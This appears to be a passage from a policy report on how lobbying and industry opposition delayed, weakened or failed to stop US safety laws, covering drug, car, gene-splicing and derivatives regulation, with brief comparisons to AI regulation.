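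Baumgartner and colleagues' data are good evidence against the idea that money reliably buys laws. They say that if it did, the richer side should win 80% of the time, or at least 60%. Their data rule out 80%. But with at most 98 contests, the margin of error on each figure is about ten percentage points, so they could have missed a real 60 to 40 advantage, which a company would happily pay for.

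Existing policy had a much clearer advantage. In 2000 nearly 100 groups wanted to abolish a 3% tax on telephone bills that dated from the Spanish-American War. They had money, public sympathy and a former White House counsel as their lobbyist, and nobody organised against them. The House passed the bill with two votes against, but the Senate had other priorities and ran out of time. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had made the tax cut affordable was gone.

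Well-funded lobbying also attracts opposition. Opponents of permanent trade relations with China recruited the Democratic vote-counting operation in the House, but supporters had the White House, three former presidents and most Republicans. Rich groups often share a side with poor ones. The telephone companies recruited consumer and Mexican-American organisations, which then won or lost along with them.

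Baumgartner and colleagues point out an important limit to this finding. Lobbyists fight over changes to existing policy, which earlier fights have already shaped. If wealthy groups won those earlier fights, they now only have to defend the result, and a study of policy changes won't include those wins. On AI, the status quo favours opponents of regulation in Washington and supporters of it in California, New York and Illinois.

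The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) compares the 98-issue study with work by the political scientist Martin Gilens, who found that the positions of a few leading interest groups do influence which policies pass. It argues that both findings can be right, because total spending on the two sides may cancel out while a few long-established groups still tend to get their way.

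### Thirteen points on a climate bill

Lobbying could still decide a particular bill even if the richer side wins only half the time. Meng and Rode (2019), in *The Social Cost of Lobbying Over Climate Policy*, tried to estimate lobbying's effect on the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The bill passed the House in 2009 and failed in the Senate. Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against it, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*.

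Meng and Rode first estimated what each company stood to gain or lose from the bill. emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* explains that people could bet on whether the bill would pass, so the betting price gave a running estimate of its chances. Meng and Rode looked at how each company's shares moved when that price moved. For example, if a 10-percentage-point rise in the chance of passage raised a company's shares by 0.5%, passage itself should be worth about 5% of the company's value. This method doesn't rely on what companies say about a bill, which Carbon Brief's *Lobbying against key US climate regulation cost society $60bn, study finds* notes may be misleading.

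They then matched these stakes with lobbying records. Companies with more to gain or lose spent more on lobbying. Expected winners spent more in total than expected losers, but the losers' lobbying was more effective.

Meng and Rode used a game-theoretic model of a lobbying contest to estimate how spending changed the bill's chance of passing. In such a model, each company spends until another dollar would no longer pay for itself. If a company has $200 million at stake, its last dollar must therefore have shifted the bill's chances by about one in 200 million. Combining these choices across companies gives an estimate of the lobbying's total effect, and the model can then estimate the bill's chances without any lobbying. The university's energy policy institute, EPIC, gives the result as a 55% chance of passage without lobbying and 42% with it. Multiplying that 13-point fall by the value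 of the climate damage the bill would have prevented gives the $60 billion "social cost" in the headlines. That implies a total value of about $460 billion for the bill.

The estimated fall in the bill's chance of passing, from 55% to 42%, is 13 percentage points, or nearly a quarter. Some accounts, including EPIC's, call it a fall of 13 percent, which would have left the chance at 48%. At the estimated odds, the bill would fail 45 times in 100 without lobbying and 58 times with it. If lobbying only ever turned passes into failures, it made the difference in 13 of those 58 failures, or about 22%. Given that the bill did fail, it would therefore probably have failed without lobbying too.

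The estimate depends heavily on its assumptions. Economic news can move both betting prices and energy shares, which would distort the estimated stakes. The model also assumes that companies know roughly what a lobbying dollar achieves, which researchers find hard to measure. Another abstract of the study, on Rode's page at the institute, gives a fall of up to 12 points in the bill's chances and a cost of $45 billion, so the two versions differ less on the bill's chances than on the cost. That abstract also puts the average return on lobbying above 400%. Companies may still have had good reason to stop where they did, because, as emLab notes, each extra dollar achieves less than the one before.

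The lobbying advantage of companies that stood to lose from the bill is probably the most useful finding for AI. It fits a system with many veto points, where opponents need to win only once. The 13-point effect may not carry over, because a carbon market creates large winners as well as losers among companies, and the winners lobbied heavily on Waxman-Markey. A frontier safety law has fewer obvious corporate winners to lobby for it.

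### Why the effect is so hard to measure

Comparing bills that companies lobbied against with bills they ignored is misleading, because companies lobby against the bills they see as threats. Suppose they ignore 50 bills that each have a 5% chance of passing, and fight 50 that each have a 60% chance, which their lobbying cuts to 40%. About 20 of the bills they fought will pass, compared with two or three of the others. A researcher who only counted which bills passed would conclude that lobbying against a bill helps it pass, even though the lobbying stopped about ten bills.

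The bias can also run the other way, making money look more influential than it is. *Corporate Climate Lobbying* (2024) cites work showing that members of Congress who receive large contributions from carbon-emitting companies are more likely to cast votes sceptical of climate policy. The money may have changed their votes, or the companies may have backed people who already held those views. Similarly, a super PAC can build up an impressive record by supporting likely winners. Kalla and Broockman's random draw avoids this problem, but researchers can't randomly assign a company's lobbying budget to bills.

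When both sides lobby, their efforts can offset each other. If each side's campaign is worth 15 points, a study of outcomes will find no effect, even though either side would lose 15 points if it alone stopped. Meng and Rode's 13 points is a net figure, the effect that remained after the supporters' lobbying had offset some of the opponents'.

Some of the most effective lobbying may stop proposals before they reach a vote, which leaves no vote to study. Committee chairs never schedule some bills, and legislators who expect a hard fight never introduce others. Baumgartner and colleagues avoided part of this problem by sampling whatever lobbyists were working on, including issues that Congress ignored, but an issue could enter their sample only if some organisation had a lobbyist on it. According to the Cato Institute's review of their book, they think the concerns of the poor are missing from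 the congressional agenda altogether. Money may therefore matter most in deciding which issues are contested. Voting records also leave out changes to a bill's wording. A company that gets a mandatory audit made voluntary before the final vote may have got most of what it wanted, even though the record shows that the bill passed over its objections.

A study of a single bill can't average across cases, so the useful evidence is a record of what a company asked for, who received the request and when, whether the text then changed, and whether anyone else wanted the same change. An amendment that closely follows a company's letter is much better evidence of influence than a large spending total. Even then, the legislator who introduced it may have already wanted the change and used the company's wording to save time, as Hall and Deardorff would expect.

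## How did drug and car safety laws pass against industry opposition?

The US drug laws of 1938 and 1962 and the car safety law of 1966 mostly support Wilson's view that such laws need someone to make use of a scandal or disaster. Opponents stalled or weakened each bill for years. Bad publicity then made open opposition almost impossible, but the companies still got some of what they asked for.

### The drug bill that waited five years

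The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 banned adulterated and mislabelled products. The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937* explains that the act did not require companies to test new medicines or get approval before selling them. To stop a seller from falsely promising a cure, the government had to prove intent to defraud.

In 1933 Royal Copeland, a New York senator and physician, introduced a bill to replace the 1906 Food and Drugs Act. Officials at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had helped to write the bill, which would have let the agency inspect factories, set standards for food, and act against false medical claims, including those in advertisements. Medicine makers fought it, as did newspapers that depended on their advertising. FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act* describes journalists and consumer groups pushing a "reluctant Congress" to sponsor the bill.

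*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007), a study of the 1938 law, lists two days of hearings in December 1933, five in early 1934 and three in March 1935. The House held twelve more that summer. The Senate passed a version of the bill in 1935 and the House passed one in 1936, but the two chambers could not agree on which agency should police advertising, and the bill died. The Senate passed it again in March 1937.

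In the early 1930s, one eyelash dye blinded women, and a popular slimming drug caused cataracts and deaths. FDA's *How did the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act come about?* says national outrage over such cases created the political will for a new law, but after four years Congress had still not passed one.

In the autumn of 1937, 71 adults and 34 children died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide. The manufacturer, S. E. Massengill, had dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous, without testing the mixture for safety. The FDA had legal grounds to seize the remaining bottles only because the word "elixir" implied that the product contained alcohol, which it did not.

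Congress passed Copeland's bill the following June, and Roosevelt signed it eight days after Copeland died. Much of it came from the old draft. In response to the deaths, Congress added its best-known provision, which required companies to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Cry Wolf Project's *Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938* calls this the first law to require drug testing before sale. The check was fairly weak, since approval was automatic after 60 days unless the FDA objected. Medicine makers also kept the FDA from regulating drug advertising. Congress gave that job to the Federal Trade Commission, which the companies expected to be milder.

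### Thalidomide and a bill about prices

Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. *Looking Back at Pharmacy and the Kefauver Hearings* (Higby, 2017) describes them as hearings into price fixing, and safety was not his main subject. An earlier report on antibiotics had examined many of the same issues. According to *The price of pills* (Wilkening, 2019), that report found that three manufacturers made 47.4% of all antibiotics by 1956 and that marketing accounted for between a third and a half of the price.

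Kefauver's 1961 bill would have made a company license its patent to competitors after three years. It would also have required proof that a drug worked, because Kefauver thought patients were paying high prices for medicines that did nothing. According to an FDA history, few people listened, especially in Congress. In June 1962, aides to senior members of the Judiciary Committee met administration officials and industry lawyers without telling Kefauver, and rewrote the bill to remove patent licensing and weaken the controls on new drugs.

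By then the thalidomide disaster in Europe was more than six months old. Thousands of children had been born with shortened or missing limbs after their mothers took the sedative during pregnancy. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had doubted the manufacturer's safety data and kept asking for more until the company withdrew its application. Kefauver gave the story to the press, and the *Washington Post* published it in July 1962. Americans then learned that the company had sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients in supposed clinical trials. According to an FDA account, 17 infants in the United States were born with deformities linked to the drug.

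Congress passed a much stronger bill within three months, and President Kennedy signed it in October. Both chambers passed it unanimously, according to Time's *New Drug Law* (1962), which credits the shock over thalidomide rather than Kefauver's three-year investigation. The magazine plainly disliked Kefauver, writing that he had wanted to put the industry "in a straitjacket". But Kefauver himself later said that his bill had been losing momentum, so he and the magazine agreed that thalidomide had rescued it.

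The disaster did not rescue all of it, though. The table compares the main provisions with their origins.

| Provision | Where it came from | In the 1962 law? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proof that a drug works | Kefauver's bill | Yes |
| FDA must approve a drug, with no automatic approval after 60 days | Drug-safety proposals strengthened after thalidomide | Yes |
| Evidence from animal tests before tests on people | Response to thalidomide | Yes |
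| Generic name in type at least half as large as the brand name | Kefauver's bill | Yes |
| Licensing of patents to bring down prices | Kefauver's bill | No |

Kefauver tried to restore a price provision on the Senate floor and lost on the same day that the Senate passed his drug bill unanimously. One newspaper ran the headline *SENATE APPROVES DRUG SAFETY BILL; VOTE UNANIMOUS* and reported his defeat on prices in the lines below. Time magazine predicted that the law would not lower any prices and might raise some by a few cents.

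The law was only loosely related to the disaster that led Congress to pass it. Thalidomide worked as a sedative, so a rule that drugs must be effective would not have stopped it. Kelsey had kept it off the market using the FDA's existing powers, as Global Health NOW points out. The gap that thalidomide exposed was in clinical trials, where a company could hand out millions of tablets with hardly any oversight. Kefauver got his effectiveness rule because it was already in a drug bill when Congress decided it had to pass something. The patent provision was in his bill too, but it would have cost the largest companies far more, and nobody could present it as protection against another thalidomide.

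### Car safety before 1966

In the early 1960s, the federal government regulated the safety of trains, ships and aircraft but left cars to the states. More than half the states had no vehicle inspection law, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). Car companies blamed crashes on drivers and roads.

Most road safety organisations took the same view, and the industry paid for some of them. The President's Committee for Traffic Safety had government offices and the president's name, but private groups supported by the car and insurance industries paid its two senior staff. The lawyer Ralph Nader called the arrangement unique in American government, according to the Federal Highway Administration's *The Changing Federal Role* (2024). He also accused the National Safety Council of protecting the car companies. The Council replied that industry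 money covered only about 14% of its spending on traffic accidents.

They also disagreed about how to measure the death rate. The Council used deaths per mile driven, which reflects the risk of each mile and had halved from 11.4 per 100 million miles in 1940 to 5.7 in 1964. Nader preferred deaths per resident, which reflects the risk of living in a country full of cars and had barely fallen, from 26.1 per 100,000 people to 24.9. Both measures are defensible, but only the second made the existing approach look like a failure.

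Representative Kenneth Roberts, an Alabama Democrat, proposed safety standards for the cars that the federal government bought. The House passed his bill in 1959 and 1962, but by Nader's account the industry blocked it in the Senate. Roberts got it through in 1964 by supporting a bill that Warren Magnuson, the chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, wanted on medical care for commercial fishermen. Roberts lost his seat that November. Nader reported that the agency writing the standards let car company engineers comment on the final draft until it went to the printers, and that the published version was weaker.

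In 1965 the House voted to withhold highway money from states without an approved safety programme, under an amendment by John Baldwin, a California Republican. House and Senate negotiators removed the penalty. The House committee later explained that it had accepted the version without it because "even hortatory language was better than nothing".

### General Motors and the votes of 1966

Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety in March 1965, with Nader as an unpaid adviser. Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* came out that November. He argued that drivers will always make mistakes, so engineers should design cars that protect people in a crash. His first chapter was about the Chevrolet Corvair, a General Motors (GM) car that he said tended to go out of control and roll over. The book attracted little attention at first.

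In January 1966 President Johnson indicated that he would propose a highway safety law, and on 2 March he sent Congress a bill that allowed, but did not require, the government to set safety standards for cars. Within days, reporters revealed that GM had hired private detectives to investigate Nader. They had asked his acquaintances about his personal life and whether he was anti-Semitic, and the articles alleged that women had been sent to proposition him. GM first called it a "routine investigation". On 22 March its president, James Roche, told Ribicoff's subcommittee that he had not known about the investigation, and apologised. Time's *The Spies Who Were Caught Cold* reports that he later returned to the witness chair and apologised again. The detectives had cost GM $6,700 and found nothing damaging.

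The book became a bestseller. Nader later said that GM's surveillance "helped the legislation" by outraging members of Congress, and the order of events partly supports him. Johnson had already sent Congress a bill before the scandal, so the scandal does not explain why there was one, but it probably helps explain why the bill became stronger in Congress, where companies would normally have expected to weaken it.

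The Senate passed a separate tyre safety bill by 79 to 0 a week after Roche's apology, according to Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls. Ribicoff attacked the main bill for leaving safety standards discretionary, and the Commerce Committee made them mandatory, with the first set due by January 1967. The Senate passed the bill by 76 to 0 on 24 June. The House passed its own version by 371 to 0 in August, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress, and approved the final text two weeks later by 365 to 0. Johnson signed it on 9 September.

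The car industry fought the bill and gave ground in stages, which counts like these do not show. The Federal Highway Administration's history recounts this retreat as the trade paper *Automotive News* traced it. The companies first wanted no bill. They then accepted one that would have let them and the states write the standards through an existing interstate commission, with only optional powers for the federal government. After the detective scandal, they told the House that they would accept mandatory federal standards if the commission kept a major role. According to *Automotive News*, the House strengthened its bill partly because members did not want to look as if they had "sold out" to the industry. At the end, a Ford vice-president speaking for the manufacturers' association called the bill "constructive legislation".

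### What the car companies kept

The car companies' best-documented win came in the Senate committee. *Safer-Car Legislation In U.S*, a June 1966 wire report archived by Papers Past, says the committee dropped criminal penalties for individual executives, as the industry had requested. The committee rejected the industry's request for an open-ended deadline to meet the standards, but let the Commerce Secretary grant extensions for major innovations.

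The change matched the request, but that does not prove that the industry changed anyone's mind. In November 1967 the Senate voted 44 to 31 against adding jail terms for company officers to a gas pipeline safety bill, according to Voteview. Many senators may simply have disliked criminal penalties for safety violations.

The companies kept other advantages too. The fine was $1,000 for each violation, with a cap of $400,000 for a related series. If each faulty car counted as one violation, a company would reach the cap at 400 cars and pay nothing for the rest. The committee expected the first standards to be those in force for government cars, which the four big manufacturers already met. By Nader's account, company engineers had helped to soften those standards the year before.

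The Act also stopped states from setting their own standards on any aspect of a car's performance that a federal standard covered. The Levin Center's summary says that state standards could be "identical or stronger", but the Act allowed stronger ones only for vehicles that a government bought for its own use, so for all other vehicles the federal standard was a ceiling. Johnson had warned state governors that the alternative was 50 different standards, which would "breed chaos". The states lost less than they would lose today under a ceiling on AI safety rules, because few of them had car design standards worth keeping.

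### The fight after the vote

Once a federal agency had the power to write car standards, car companies moved their lobbying to the agency and the White House. In 1970 the agency adopted a rule, due to take effect in 1973, that required new cars to protect people in a crash without their having to do anything. In practice, this meant airbags or automatic seat belts.

In April 1971 Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca, the chairman and president of Ford, complained to President Nixon in the Oval Office. Nixon's secret taping system recorded Iacocca saying that "safety has really killed all of our business", as quoted in Cry Wolf Project's *National Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966*. Within a year the agency had moved the deadline to August 1975. In the meantime, companies could instead fit an interlock, which stopped a car from starting until the people in the front seats had fastened their belts.

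The tape and the delay are strong evidence that the appeal worked, but they do not prove it. The agency also had its own reasons to slow down. The companies were telling it that airbags were not ready, and in 1972 a federal court found that the agency had not properly specified the dummies for its crash tests.

Most manufacturers chose the interlock for their 1974 models, and drivers hated it. A bag of groceries on the passenger seat could stop the car from starting. Congress banned interlock requirements in October 1974. The same act made manufacturers repair safety defects free of charge and let Congress veto future airbag rules. President Gerald Ford signed it and urged Americans to "buckle up for safety" (Ford Library, 1974). The companies had spent years trying to weaken the safety rules, but annoyed drivers got this one repealed after a single model year.

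That left the agency with no strategy by the end of 1974 for either getting airbags into cars or getting people to wear belts, according to a history of the dispute summarised by NCJRS, a US Justice Department reference service. GM then joined the other companies in trying to stop the airbag rule. The Carter administration issued a new airbag rule in 1977, and the Reagan administration cancelled it in 1981 before it took effect.

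The insurer State Farm went to court over the cancellation, a change from 1965, when Nader had complained that insurers took little interest in safer cars. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the agency had acted unlawfully. The agency had said that manufacturers would comply by fitting automatic belts that drivers could detach. All nine justices agreed that it should then have considered requiring airbags and had given no reason for not doing so. The opinion said the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war against the airbag".

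The Court required the agency to justify dropping a rule much as it would have to justify adopting one, though it did not order anyone to install airbags. The decision took away part of the advantage opponents of regulation usually have. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, the Transportation Secretary, issued a new rule that would lapse if enough states made people wear seat belts. Many states passed belt laws, but not enough to cancel the rule. Congress later required front airbags in all new cars from the 1998 model year, more than 25 years after the first rule.

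The number of lives the 1966 law saved is harder to establish. Annual deaths kept rising until 1972, when they reached 54,589, although the rate per mile was already falling. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, credits the law with cutting deaths by 80% and saving more than 3.5 million lives by 2014, according to the Levin Center. The 80% figure matches the fall in deaths per mile. Annual deaths fell by only about a third because Americans were driving much more. The estimate of lives saved is probably too high if it assumes that the death rate would have stayed at its 1966 level, since the rate had halved between 1940 and 1964, before the law passed.

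### Do disasters produce laws?

*Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* reports that scholars commonly see new regulatory laws as following crises, and presents this "tragedy narrative" as an alternative to the theory of regulatory capture. In this narrative, a dramatic event shows the public the harm an unregulated market can do, and the outcry forces politicians to act.

Disasters only partly explain the three laws. Copeland's bill was more than four years old when the elixir deaths began, and Kefauver's was over a year old when the thalidomide story broke. The car law had no single disaster behind it. Around 49,000 people died on American roads in 1965, but they died a few at a time, and the public's attention was caught instead by a company spying on its critic. In all three cases, a committed legislator had already held hearings, and Congress already had a bill to amend. Without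 that work, Congress might have spent the months of greatest outrage working out what to do.

News coverage at home, rather than the disasters themselves, set the timing. The European birth defects were already public knowledge when the Judiciary Committee's aides weakened Kefauver's bill in June 1962. In July, Americans learned from a newspaper about a near miss in their own country, in a story that had a heroine and a company to blame.

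A bigger problem is that these histories cover only laws that passed. Suppose 100 disasters lead to ten laws. A historian who studies those ten laws will find a disaster behind each one and may conclude that disasters produce laws, even though 90 of the disasters did not. A fair test would start from a list of disasters and count how many led to laws.

A disaster, a drafted bill and committed sponsors are often not enough to pass a safety law. After a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in 2012, a proposal to expand background checks on gun buyers got 54 votes in the Senate, six short of the 60 it needed. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing 11 workers, the House passed a bill to tighten the rules on offshore drilling, but the Senate never voted on it.

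GM sold cars for years with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags, and its own compensation fund accepted 124 death claims. Two senators proposed criminal penalties for executives who hide deadly defects, a measure the industry had got removed in 1966. A Senate committee voted it down, according to the Center for Auto Safety's *Senate Committee’s No Vote Incenses Lawmakers Seeking Auto Safety Reforms*. Nader, writing for Common Dreams (2016), blamed Republicans for blocking a bill with the same aim, even after Volkswagen had admitted cheating on emissions tests. Congress did raise the maximum civil fine in 2015, from $35 million to $105 million, but as in 1966 it increased the penalty for companies without adding criminal penalties for their executives.

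## How were earlier safety bills defeated, delayed or weakened?

Scandals made it hard for the drug and car companies to oppose safety bills in public, but opponents of later bills were less constrained. In the late 1970s, biologists convinced Congress that gene splicing was safer than they had first feared. In 1998 the Treasury and the Federal Reserve stopped a smaller agency from looking into the derivatives market, and cigarette companies defeated a bill that had 57 votes in the Senate. Congress regulated derivatives only after a financial crisis, and tobacco only after the largest cigarette company switched sides.

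### Gene splicing, 1975 to 1978

In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice a gene from one organism into the DNA of another. They called the result recombinant DNA and usually grew it in E. coli, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut. In 1971 a Stanford laboratory planned to put genes from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into E. coli. A biologist from outside the laboratory phoned to object, and its head, Paul Berg, called off the experiment. Three years later Berg and several colleagues publicly asked scientists to postpone the riskiest kinds of experiment.

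In February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how work with recombinant DNA could resume. According to *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research* (Peterson, 2010), they agreed that precautions should match the risk of each experiment, that scientists should use bacteria that cannot survive outside a laboratory, and that nobody should yet attempt certain experiments, such as those with genes for toxins. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) reports that David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technique.

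The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research in the United States, turned the agreement into detailed guidelines. Its committee's draft was looser than the Asilomar agreement, and 48 biologists signed a protest, so the committee tightened it. The final version, from June 1976, set four levels of containment. The strictest required an isolated laboratory with air pressure low enough that air would leak in rather than out. Scientists who broke the guidelines could lose their NIH money, but this penalty didn't affect drug companies that funded their own research.

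Cities began to act on their own. Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, imposed a three-month moratorium on the research in the summer of 1976 and extended it by four months. A citizens' board recommended allowing work that followed the NIH guidelines, and the city council agreed in February 1977, according to Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, an article in Harvard's student newspaper.

Members of Congress introduced 12 bills on the subject in 1977 and 1978. At first a law looked almost certain. The Environmental Law Reporter (1977) described a near-consensus that some federal legislation would pass. Time's *Doomsday* quoted the health secretary, Joseph Califano, telling a Senate hearing that there was "no reasonable alternative to regulation under law".

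The two main bills differed over who would be in charge, as Sullivan's *Legislating the Laboratories* described in the *New York Times* that summer. Senator Edward Kennedy's bill would have created an 11-member national commission to license and inspect laboratories, including six members who had never worked in biological research. Representative Paul Rogers's bill left regulation to the health secretary, advised by a committee. Kennedy's bill also carried fines of up to $10,000 a day, according to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*.

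Many biologists had asked Congress for a law that spring because they feared that each university town would set its own rules, but they turned against Kennedy's version once they saw what was in it. Harlyn Halvorson, the immediate past president of the American Society for Microbiology, led a coalition of more than two dozen scientific groups. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that they complained the bill would create a needless bureaucracy, punish violations too harshly and give non-biologists too much control. These societies did not oppose all regulation, since Halvorson said the House bill met most of the coalition's principles. James Watson, who had shared a Nobel Prize for work on the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 appeal for a pause and regretted it. According to *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, he campaigned against any legislation at all.

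The scientists' strongest argument came from new evidence. In June 1977 about 50 experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, where they heard that tests on human volunteers suggested the usual laboratory strain of E. coli, K12, could not establish itself outside the laboratory. They agreed unanimously that inserting new DNA could not turn K12 into the cause of an epidemic. That summer 277 scientists at two research conferences signed protests against the bills, one of which said that nobody had found any sign of actual danger. The Falmouth finding was narrower, covering only one strain and one kind of harm. Jonathan King, a biologist at MIT, complained to Chira that NIH had no programme for measuring the risks and was loosening its rules "without any scientific criteria whatsoever".

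Delay also helped the opponents. Shortly before the August 1977 recess, a university lobbyist told Fields, "We hope they won't take the bill up so it can fester awhile."

Early in 1978 Rogers and Harley Staggers, chairman of the House committee handling the legislation, proposed a smaller bill. It would have applied the NIH safety rules to everyone for two years, with a $5,000 civil penalty, while a commission studied what to do next. The director of NIH, Donald Fredrickson, personally called it the most promising solution so far. In *The Recombinant DNA Act*, a House staff paper from the same months, Zimmerman blamed the failure of the 1977 bills on a flood of procedural amendments and on scientists who misunderstood administrative law. He predicted that preemption would cause the most trouble this time, with university administrators lobbying for it and environmental groups against it.

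Harvard, still angry about the Cambridge moratorium, lobbied especially hard for federal rules that would override stricter local ones. It formed a group called Friends of DNA with two other universities, sent a newsletter to about 75 more and hired a lobbyist. When an amendment weakened the override in the House bill, Harvard withdrew its support, and Staggers asked a Harvard lobbyist to write a new bill. Congressional staff told Chira that Harvard's draft contained procedural errors. Rogers wrote another version that restored the strong override, Staggers accepted it, and by the summer of 1978 it had passed out of committee. Kennedy thought towns should be free to set stricter rules, and aides expected his bill to fail in the Senate without an override. Congress passed none of the 12 bills.

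Instead, NIH revised its own guidelines, effective January 1979. The new version exempted many experiments and relaxed the precautions for others. Califano gave non-scientists more seats on the committee that oversaw the guidelines, and asked agencies such as the FDA to use their existing powers over private laboratories. Soon afterwards, Fredrickson wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that there was no need to revive the attempts to pass a statute.

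This history can be read as experts correcting an exaggerated fear. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* says that three decades of this research had not accidentally produced any new epidemic pathogen. A commission of mostly non-biologists might also have been slow to accept evidence that the research was safer than feared. Even NIH, which wanted to loosen its guidelines within six months of issuing them, took two and a half years to do it. LeRoy Walters, who later served on the oversight committee, estimates in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the caution set the field back by two or three years at most.

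The other reading is that the scientists being regulated wrote their own rules. NIH was paying for the research it was supposed to restrain, and molecular biologists drafted the guidelines. Some of them, or their universities, also had money at stake. Yi points out that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, three months before Asilomar. One of the inventors, Stanley Cohen, later worked hard against legislation, though he said he would not profit personally from the patent. In early 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned a rat insulin gene using a carrier that NIH had not yet certified. Its scientists kept working with the clones after discovering the breach and destroyed them only later.

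Both readings fit the facts. As far as anyone can tell, the scientists were right about the danger, but in 1977 they couldn't have known that for every organism they might use. The good outcome also doesn't settle whether companies should have had a legal duty to follow the guidelines. The modest two-year bill would have created that duty without Kennedy's commission, but the House and Senate never agreed on whether towns could set stricter rules.

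### Derivatives, 1998 to 2010

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil. In a common type, the swap, a company with a variable-rate loan might pay a bank a fixed rate and receive the variable rate in return. Dealers sell most swaps privately, or "over the counter", rather than on an exchange, so in the 1990s no regulator could see the whole market.

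On 7 May 1998 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the small agency that regulates futures exchanges, published a "concept release" to ask whether its rules for over-the-counter derivatives should change. Its chair, Brooksley Born, had not yet proposed any rules. *Lessons Learned?*, a business school case study, puts the market at $29 trillion in notional value, meaning the sums used to calculate payments, which are far larger than the payments themselves.

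Within hours, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) chairman Arthur Levitt announced that they had "grave concerns". POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives* quotes an email from the following month in which a White House budget analyst wrote that the three agencies had already drafted a bill to stop the CFTC from making any rules until after the 2000 fiscal year.

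Opponents of regulating swaps argued that even raising the question was dangerous. US law generally required futures contracts to trade on an exchange, and a court could refuse to enforce one that did not. If the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) hinted that swaps were a kind of future, a company that had lost money on one might refuse to pay, claiming that the contract had always been illegal. In support, the U.S. Treasury cited a claim by the dealers' trade association that earlier legal doubts had driven much of the swaps business abroad. The risk was real, but Congress could have removed it by declaring existing contracts valid while still letting the CFTC regulate new ones.

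It is hard to tell how much of the opposition came from the banks. Public Citizen's *Unregulated Derivatives Trading* repeats a well-known story that Lawrence Summers, then a senior Treasury official, telephoned Born before the release and said he had 13 bankers in his office predicting the worst financial crisis since the Second World War if she went ahead. If the story is accurate, the banks had direct access to a senior official, but officials may already have agreed with them. Greenspan had long believed that large traders could police each other.

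Born fought the Treasury's bill in Congress, telling senators in July that it would prevent the CFTC from acting even in a market emergency (Born, *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998). An emergency came in September, when the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which had used derivatives and borrowed money to build enormous positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for 14 financial firms to put in $3.6 billion to save it. In a speech that autumn, Born noted that her release had raised most of the problems the fund exposed, including secrecy and excessive borrowing (CFTC, *The Lessons of Long-Term Capital*, 1998).

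The near-collapse of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management in September 1998 did not help Brooksley Born, the CFTC chair, who had raised the possibility of regulating swaps. In October Congress put a moratorium of about six months on new CFTC rules for swaps into a huge spending bill. When the thalidomide news broke, Congress already had a drug bill it could strengthen. In 1998 the only active bills would have restrained the regulator, and the emergency ended before ordinary people lost any money.

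The chairmen of the two agriculture committees, which oversee the CFTC, had asked a working group of the same four agencies to study the market. Born left in 1999, and that November the group, which now included her successor, unanimously recommended keeping most swaps between large institutions outside the CFTC's authority.

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of December 2000 barred the CFTC from regulating most over-the-counter derivatives and left the SEC little more than the power to pursue fraud. Congress passed it as part of a spending bill, which the Senate approved without a recorded vote. The Act also overrode state laws against gambling and "bucket shops", businesses where customers bet on prices without buying anything. States might otherwise have used those laws against swaps that paid out when a company defaulted, if the buyer had never lent that company money. The futures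 exchanges, which competed with derivatives dealers, might have demanded equal regulation for both. They accepted lighter rules for themselves instead, so the industry stayed united.

In September 2008 the insurer AIG ran short of cash, largely because it had sold protection against defaults on hundreds of billions of dollars of debt without setting aside enough to cover it. The government began its rescue with an $85 billion loan. Six of the ten members of the official commission of inquiry later called the 2000 Act a key turning point on the way to the crisis, and the other four dissented. Greenspan insisted that regulating derivatives would not have prevented the crisis, according to a 2008 news report republished by IATP, a farm policy institute. Derivatives did not cause the bad mortgage lending behind the crisis, and the market for swaps on defaults was tiny when Born raised her questions.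 Still, if dealers had been required to report their trades, regulators would have seen how exposed AIG was.

Born's opponents delayed regulation by 12 years, until the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 gave the CFTC and the SEC power over the swaps market. The Senate passed the act by 60 votes to 39. It required dealers to report their trades and to send most standard swaps through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect deposits in case either fails.

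### The tobacco bill of 1998

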